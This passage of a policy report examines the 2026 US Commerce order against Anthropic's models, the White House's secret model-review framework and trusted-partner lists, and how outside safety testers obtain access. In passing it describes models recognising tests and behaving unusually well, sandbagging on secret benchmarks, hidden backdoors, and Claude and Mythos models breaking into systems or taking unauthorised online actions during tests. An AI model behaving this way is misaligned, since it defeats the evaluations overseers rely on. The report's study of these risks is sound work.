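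Other facts make revenge a less likely motive. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. The February measures were meant to be permanent, whereas Commerce negotiated from the first week and ended its order within three weeks. Anthropic was also not the only developer under pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although only Anthropic received a legal order.

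The charge that the order was arbitrary is easier to support, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. The government had no published threshold for when a jailbreak justifies recalling a model. It gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and it acted after the release, when customers had begun to build on Fable 5. Transformer says governments may need the power to block dangerous models, but it called this decision "entirely arbitrary". Anthropic similarly said on the night of the order that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

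There was also no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's description is correct, Amazon's technique would have scored near the bottom on the first criterion, giving officials a reason to ask for a fix rather than a recall.

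### Who was on the list of approved organisations

Under the June permission, the government decided which organisations could access Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted those named in an annex, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organisations as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". No more precise criteria became public, nor did whether Anthropic had proposed any of the names.

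The list followed the logic of the original order only loosely. A French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, but a French hospital could not, even one Anthropic had already vetted for Glasswing. If the worry was that the model's abilities would leak to hostile intelligence services, an organisation's security should have mattered more than its country.

An organisation left off the list had few options, and none was an appeal against its exclusion. Lutnick had told Anthropic how to apply for individual licences, so a customer could ask the company to apply on its behalf. The customer could also go to court, as Legion did, or ask a politician for help. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Representative Liccardo's office said that this new use of export controls raised important questions for the wider American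 AI industry.

The position of foreign partners became less clear after the order ended, 18 days after it began. From 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give them Mythos 5, but Techzine reports that the model stayed with approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access. This informal restriction had no stated end, and there was no longer a licence for Anthropic to seek or an order for foreign partners to challenge.

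### What the interruption cost

Nobody has published a total for the losses from the order. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which is hard to accept in full because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models worked throughout. For most customers, the order meant going back to the tool they had used the week before. Companies that had already moved their products to Fable 5 or promised it to clients lost more.

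Security teams had stronger grounds for complaint because Mythos 5 was meant for their work. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defence. Officials justified the order by the need to protect government systems, but it also took a tool from people who help protect those systems. The British institute had to break off its testing, and some NSA analysts learned on the day of the order that they would lose the model.

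In the longer term, the order may reduce trust in American suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other products, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop their own. A hospital in Spain that relied on Fable 5 now knows that an official in Washington can cut off its access in an evening, for a reason unrelated to the hospital. The hospital could reduce that risk by keeping a second model ready. The safest choice would be one with downloadable weights, which nobody else can switch off.

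## The White House review framework and its unpublished list of trusted partners

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful models before release. It also directed them to create a process for developers and the government to choose together which outside parties would get those models early. Officials finished the framework by 1 August, went through it with a group of AI companies, and declined to publish it.

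### What the order contains

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers new models. It starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. Officials must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The decision does not depend on other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons.

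A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. Under the order, the selection is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner or set any criteria, application procedure or deadline for becoming one.

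Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that, under the order's wording, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. No provision limits how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so in theory the public might never get it. Developers would rarely agree to that, because they earn most of their money from ordinary customers, but the lack of a limit matters to a company that competes with a trusted partner and does not know how long it will be behind.

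Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and the other provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. The order therefore does not require developers to take part, and organisations that officials pass over have no claim under it.

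In Section 2, which covers defending computer systems, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told CISA, the government's civilian cyber security agency, to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Glasswing's selection tended to miss small organisations like these. But the order does not connect this help with the choice of trusted partners, so a rural hospital cannot tell whether receiving it would lead to being chosen as one.

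### GPT-5.6 as the first test

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 about five weeks before the framework was due. It had been showing the model to officials for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met them at the White House in early June. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to restrict the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to do this before a release.

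The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. Altman told his staff in a memo, reported by the technology news site The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the participants, and that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

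Sharing a list could mean only sending it to officials for information. Altman's memo is probably better evidence, since he was explaining to his own employees why they could not launch as planned. The memo suggests that officials could veto a customer, but it is unclear who proposed the names.

OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement, saying such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. The company said it accepted the restriction as the best way to reach wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for later models.

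Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and Axios reported this the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, after a 13-day preview (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Altman had told staff to hope for a general release after a couple of weeks, so the timing was fairly predictable for OpenAI, at least once the preview had begun.

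It is much less clear what the government wanted in return. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, reports that OpenAI altered its plans or its models in discussions with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. Altman said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. But he did not describe any of the changes, so another developer would have to find out what officials wanted through its own negotiation.

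The White House rejected the whole description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases. This accurately describes the order, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo unless "permission" means only permission required by law.

### Gold Eagle

In mid-July the administration announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a system that receives reports of software flaws, identifies the most urgent, avoids duplicate scanning and sends repair information to defenders in government and business. The system had already begun receiving reports. The announcement does not mention decisions about who may use a model.

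On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was taking over the choice of organisations that could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the Gold Eagle programme would put the White House in charge of approving partners for new models. According to Quartz (2026), the companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into any launch, which put the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

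A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation was voluntary. CNBC's sources, however, were talking mainly about partners. The order gives the government a part in selecting partners, so an official could deny that the government approves releases without denying that it helps choose them.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse required by Section 2 and does not alter the separate process for models in Section 3. Some of the same agencies are responsible for both, so CNBC's source may have attached a real plan for approving partners to the wrong programme. Alternatively, officials may have meant to give Gold Eagle a second role and dropped the idea, or never announced it.

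Later events support only part of CNBC's account. In the application route that Anthropic opened in October, the US government takes part only in reviews for the highest tier. OpenAI's published terms for Daybreak don't mention government approval. The government may still influence who gets a model before launch, a stage for which neither company publishes a procedure, but it has not visibly taken over all of either scheme.

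### The framework that officials would not publish

The administration announced that it had met the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

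On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing. Several staff-level meetings took place that day, which may explain the difference. Companies that weren't invited learned about the rules from leaks.

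The leaks, mostly to Axios, add some detail to the order but leave its main gaps open.

| | The order of 2 June | The framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| **Who decides** | The NSA director, on whether a model is covered | Officials from various agencies, on the review |
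| **Government access** | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with a model close to its final form |
| **Security during review** | Requirements to be set | High-security storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' use |
| **Who can be a trusted partner** | Not defined | Unclear, including for foreign governments |

The framework does not cover models with downloadable weights, though The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials were considering adding them. The exemption spares companies that publish weights from review, but some were unhappy with it because customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Nolan notes that the framework also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry US officials most.

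Secrecy also weakens a voluntary scheme. The news organisation Semafor reported that companies left out of the briefing might not submit their models because they knew too little about the process. The government would then lose the chance to test those models, and the order gives it no other way to get access to them.

Would-be partners knew even less than uninvited developers. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but no published document explained how to join. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found the same uncertainty among American allies. The European Union declined to comment on whether it might qualify, and Britain did not reply. Both had lost time over Mythos 5 in June and needed to know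 whether this could happen again with the next model.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, whose signatories agree on little else and range from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts for confidentiality or national security, but said it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

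Another group, the non-profit Protect Democracy, had already gone to court. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. It also requested the names of companies that the government had invited or considered, and the legal authority for the review. It received no substantive answer, according to its court brief, and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and the same two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

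In mid-October, the framework's text was still unavailable despite the letter and the lawsuit. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed at that time what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

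The public could not read the rules, and it had also lost access to the review results. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while the government put the order into effect.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics of several political persuasions have called the arrangement a licensing system in effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the order had created an involuntary approval regime whose requirements nobody knew. According to the post, even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the result looked "far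 more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that a secret testing regime is contrary to the rule of law.

Conner makes this argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. His argument rests on the connection between the events. Two weeks after Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI agreed to a request that had no legal force, knowing what had just happened to its main competitor. One of the officials OpenAI negotiated with was Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic.

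The White House can reply that nobody has to submit a model, that the order forbids a licensing requirement, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within two weeks. As far as is publicly known, the administration has not punished any company for staying out of the framework. Open models are exempt, and companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several more powerful models since August, so the review has evidently not held up releases for long.

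"Licensing" fairly describes how officials treated a few leading models in June and July. It is unclear whether the term still fits, as little evidence has emerged since then, mainly because the framework is secret. Officials may now only run tests and offer advice, or they may be telling developers which customers to exclude.

The voluntary label has a drawback for organisations seeking access, though. A licensing agency has to refuse an application to keep someone out, and the applicant can usually ask for reasons or challenge the refusal in court. If officials don't grant permissions, there is no refusal to challenge. Suppose a bank learns that a competitor had GPT-5.6 two weeks before it did. OpenAI can say that the government approved the customers, the government can say that OpenAI made the decision, and the order gives the bank no rights it can enforce against either. A formal licensing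 law would restrict developers more, but it would probably give the bank a better chance of correcting a mistake.

Conner also worries about deliberate abuse. He imagines the government secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but publishing the list or the criteria would let people rule it out.

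### Secret tests and secret criteria

There are good reasons to keep some parts of the system secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking tasks in the benchmark could train its model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. It could also block those tasks while leaving similar ones open. A foreign intelligence service might learn from the tasks which kinds of attack American officials feared most. The threshold is also sensitive, because thieves could use a list of the models above it to identify which weights were worth stealing.

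Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Ordinary exams work the same way. Learner drivers know that their test will include junctions and parking, but not which route the examiner will take. Keeping the route secret makes it harder to cheat, and learners can still prepare.

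A company that wants to be a trusted partner has no public criteria to prepare for. A regional electricity supplier, for example, might want to use a model to check its control software before attackers get a similar one. If the criteria were public, it could see that it needed, say, an outside security audit and a named officer responsible for the model, and could arrange both. Without public criteria, it can only try to get the attention of the right official. Just Security quotes the law firm A&O Shearman advising companies to engage "proactively" with the agencies so that they are well placed for selection. That is sensible advice to a client, but rewarding such engagement is a poor way to find the best defenders, because it favours organisations that already have lawyers and contacts in Washington.

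Publishing criteria helps impostors forge the evidence they need to qualify. The government could follow OpenAI, which publishes its requirements for applicants but keeps the details of its identity checks secret. Some likely criteria, such as running a power grid, would also be hard for a front company to fake.

Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework is still changing. A Semafor columnist similarly suggested that the government had no settled method to hide yet. This is plausible, since the reports describe many terms as undefined, and it makes the secrecy look less sinister, but it is not a strong reason to keep the framework secret. OpenAI changed the terms of Trusted Access several times during 2026 and kept them public throughout. Publishing an unfinished rule also lets more people correct it than showing it only to a few large companies, which have an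 interest in excluding some kinds of competitor.

Secret rules may still restrain the people who apply them. An agency could write exact criteria, keep them secret, and have an inspector with a security clearance check each decision against them. Applicants would still be unable to prepare, but officials would find it harder to favour a friend. Nobody has reported any such check on the choice of trusted partners. According to the leaks, even the review of models is shared among officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge. The framework therefore does very little to help would-be partners prepare or to restrain the officials who choose them, although the developers who were briefed can at least plan around the 30 days.

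Whether to publish the partners' names is a harder question than whether to publish the criteria. A public list would help attackers choose whose accounts to steal, so Anthropic had some reason to leave most of Glasswing's first members unnamed. Publishing the number of partners in each industry, and how many of them are small, would barely help attackers and would show whether the partners included any of the rural hospitals and community banks mentioned in Trump's order.

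## Access for outside safety testers

When a developer turns away a safety tester, everyone else loses an independent check on the developer's claims about its model, whereas a bank that fails to become a trusted partner just loses a useful tool. Outside evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, need more than customers do. They have to see how the model behaves without its safeguards, since an attacker may find a way around them. They also need to know how the developer built and tested the model, and they need time to design their own tests. Their position is awkward because the company they may criticise decides whether to give them access again.

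### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide a tester's access into three parts. *Model access* ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. *Model information* covers the training data, the settings in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. The developer can disclose a minimal, substantial or comprehensive amount about each. Minimal disclosure of test results may be a one-line assurance. For example, OpenAI confirmed to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Substantial disclosure would add the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure would add the full reports and transcripts. The *time frame* ranges from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

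The paper combines these parts into three access levels.

| | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | Questions and answers, including versions without refusals or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
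| **Level 2** | Also fine-tuning on the tester's data, and the probabilities behind each piece of text | Also tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | A large improvement in ability |
| **Level 3** | Also a full view of the internals, and custom training methods | Also the detailed contents of the training data, full test reports, filter settings | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

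The paper's short definition of white-box access includes fine-tuning, but its detailed levels put ordinary fine-tuning in the middle and reserve only custom training methods for the top.

Being generous with one part of a tester's access does not fully make up for a lack of another. Comprehensive documents are of little use to a tester who has no time to read them. Some models contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour, and a tester who can only ask the model questions will struggle to find it even with the complete training data.

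Developers have often given less than Level 1. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, had a week or less to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside testers more than 20 business days.

### What limited access hides

A tester with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If the model fails to explain how to attack a power station, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following standing instructions to decline. It may also have recognised the test and behaved unusually well. Apollo raised this last concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Knowing the instructions helps testers check the second explanation, while fine-tuning the model or examining its internals can help them check the others.

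Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals brought out dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. Those experiments used models with downloadable weights, because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They are good evidence that black-box tests can miss dangerous abilities, but they don't show how much such tests miss in the leading closed models.

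Testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they cannot build new tests or repeat the ones that failed. They can also overestimate a danger if they have no time to check a surprising result.

### Why developers set limits

Developers worry mainly about theft. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its size and parts of its design, and a tester's notes may include working methods for defeating its safeguards. A tester who has worked inside one company may also take its trade secrets to the next, even without stealing a file.

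Attackers have targeted outside testers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. It still called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

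Another reason is staff time, because someone at the developer has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. A long test can delay that release, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the tester may end up examining a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a single member of staff who deals with the tester. That seems right for security, but staff time is harder to save because supervising a reading room also takes staff.

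### Voluntary agreements with government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI test frontier models under voluntary agreements. CAISI signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and further agreements followed in May 2026. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the search for backdoors in foreign systems. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

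These institutes have sometimes had unusually good access to safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, along with details of their design, their known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers assigned. A tester with an ordinary account sees only that a disguised request failed, while one who can see the score knows whether it almost got through and can adjust the disguise.

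A government institute also doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it cannot insist on seeing the next model. For example, AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, but the June export order still cut it off from Mythos 5. The White House framework's 30-day window for government access is voluntary as well.

The agreements are not always entirely voluntary. Anthropic's June promise to admit US government testers before a broad release, for instance, was one of the conditions for ending the export order. Such pressure can get testers access, but it gives the public no right to the results. After officials paused the American institute's public reports, the institute could test a model thoroughly without anyone outside the government and the developer learning what it found.

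### The European Union's code of practice

The EU has gone further towards a standing rule. Its AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by testing how they respond to attacks. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. Signatories promise independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues.

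The clearest commitment is on time, with signatories accepting that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. They must also provide the model's specification, standing instructions, training data and past test results where relevant to the risk. After release, outside evaluators must be able to use the versions with the fewest safety measures and see the models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that testers probably need the same access before release, since the cost and security risk are much the same.

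The code is vaguer about how far into the model a tester may look. Access has to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their own three levels but accept that other readings are possible. "Best practice" is an especially weak standard because, unlike a fixed number of days, it depends on what developers already do. If they all gave testers only a chat window, that could pass for best practice.

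A signatory may go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when, for the risk in question, its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

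Both exceptions are sensible, since there are few good testers and repeating every test after a small update would waste their time. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies. A company that demanded a very expensive security set-up could truthfully report that no small evaluator had qualified. EU officials can challenge such a claim, but by then the model may be on sale. The code would be harder to evade if it also limited what developers could require of testers.

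### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A tester can sometimes negotiate much deeper access than either of these arrangements guarantees. METR did so in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used in training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

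Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so the evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions.

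Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public from what METR published, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

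METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Readers can examine METR's estimate from benchmark scores (1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), but not most of the evidence that METR found more persuasive. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

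Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or reject. An evaluator's verdict is therefore partly a judgement call, and other researchers cannot learn from it or build standards on it without seeing the evidence. Her argument applies especially to material that even the people who saw it found hard to interpret.

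Anthropic still had a respectable reason to withhold the information, because publishing it could help other companies speed up and so worsen the problem METR was studying. But the information is also commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much for competitive advantage. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could check METR's interpretation and whether each redaction was necessary without revealing anything to competitors.

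Private access clearly changed what METR could find. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models as low, but that the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. A tester with only the public report would have had much less reason to question it.

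METR depended on Anthropic for access but still criticised it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too badly framed to show much. But METR also noted in the review that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

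Private access does not always lead to heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That study was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them. Competitors would have more reason to want the findings of the later study, which was about how fast Anthropic was progressing.

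Private arrangements are harder to trust when the tester has financial ties to the developer. In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, that Anthropic would fund the work directly, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not be financially dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it still has a reason to protect their business relationship. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that no standards yet exist for what embedded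 evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Answering a request with conditions

A developer worried about security can let a tester in under certain conditions instead of refusing. Hurel and colleagues drew up an Access–Risk Matrix to help developers find conditions that fit the request. Its rows are kinds of access, such as asking the model questions, reading its internals, changing them or seeing training data. Its columns are security risks, such as theft of the model or of passwords. A cell is rated High if that kind of access is the main way the harm could happen, Medium if it makes the harm noticeably easier, and Low if it contributes only indirectly. Cells have no rating where the risk does not apply.

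The ratings are expert judgements based on published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 specialists, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, which may have influenced its focus. The matrix covers the risks of admitting a tester but not the risks of leaving a dangerous model untested, so it is useful for designing access conditions but cannot settle whether a test is worth the risk.

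Suppose a four-person firm asks to test an unreleased model's hacking ability for 20 business days. It wants API access to a version that doesn't refuse requests, along with the model's written reasoning. This request falls under the matrix's row for questions and answers, which is the source of the ratings below. The conditions are based on controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

| Risk | Rating | A condition that would reduce it |
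|---|---|---|
| Training a copy on the model's answers | Medium | A limit on queries, and regular review of the logs |
| Working out how the developer built the model | Low | A check for suspicious patterns of questions |
| Finding ways past the safeguards | High | A duty to report them privately to the developer first |
| Using the model for a real attack | Medium | Vetting of all four people, and a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
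| Leaking results by accident | Low | Secure storage, and a duty to report any leak |
| Theft of the firm's login | Medium | Hardware security keys, and a security check before access begins |
| Access continuing after the test | Medium | An account that expires automatically on the last day |

The firm could still do its test under these conditions, unless the developer set the query limit too low. The one High rating is less alarming than it looks, because a tester whose model doesn't refuse requests has little need for a jailbreak. But the lack of refusals also means that the risk of a real attack probably deserves a rating above Medium. The matrix has no separate row for a model without refusals, so the developer has to adjust these ratings itself.

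The developer should also add a condition about the model's own behaviour. Hurel and colleagues largely set that subject aside to focus on what people do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as the tests required, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. In a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute deliberately gave it internet access. The four-person firm should therefore run the model on practice machines with no outside connection, and the developer should check this before the first test.

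If the firm also asked to fine-tune the model, the request would fall partly under the row for changing a model's internals, where tampering, bypassing safeguards, real-world attacks and lingering access are all rated High. The developer could still agree to part of the request by fine-tuning an isolated copy on its own servers with the firm's data, letting the firm query that copy, and deleting it when the test ends.

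## Two older systems: vulnerability disclosure and controlled-access genetic data

The AI access schemes of 2026 are too new for anyone to know how they will perform in the long run, but two older systems have been running for decades. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives the maker time to fix it before telling the public. With *controlled-access genetic data*, a public agency or charity lets approved scientists study the genes and health records of research volunteers. Writers on AI policy cite the first as an example to copy and the second partly as a warning.

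### How security researchers came to report flaws

Researchers once had no agreed way to report a flaw in someone else's software. Some published their findings straight away on mailing lists such as BugTraq or in magazines such as Phrack, so attackers could learn of a flaw as soon as the software's maker did. Makers sometimes denied that the flaw existed or treated the person who reported it as a criminal. This account comes from a paper by four employees of the American telecoms company Comcast, published by Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. The employees propose rules for early access to AI models similar to those since agreed for reporting flaws. Comcast has an interest in the proposal because it would probably qualify for access.

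The first coordination centre, CERT/CC, opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, shortly after a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Other organisations set up their own centres, and several joined CERT/CC in founding an international forum called FIRST. Agreement on the details of disclosure took much longer, and the international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, first appeared in 2014.

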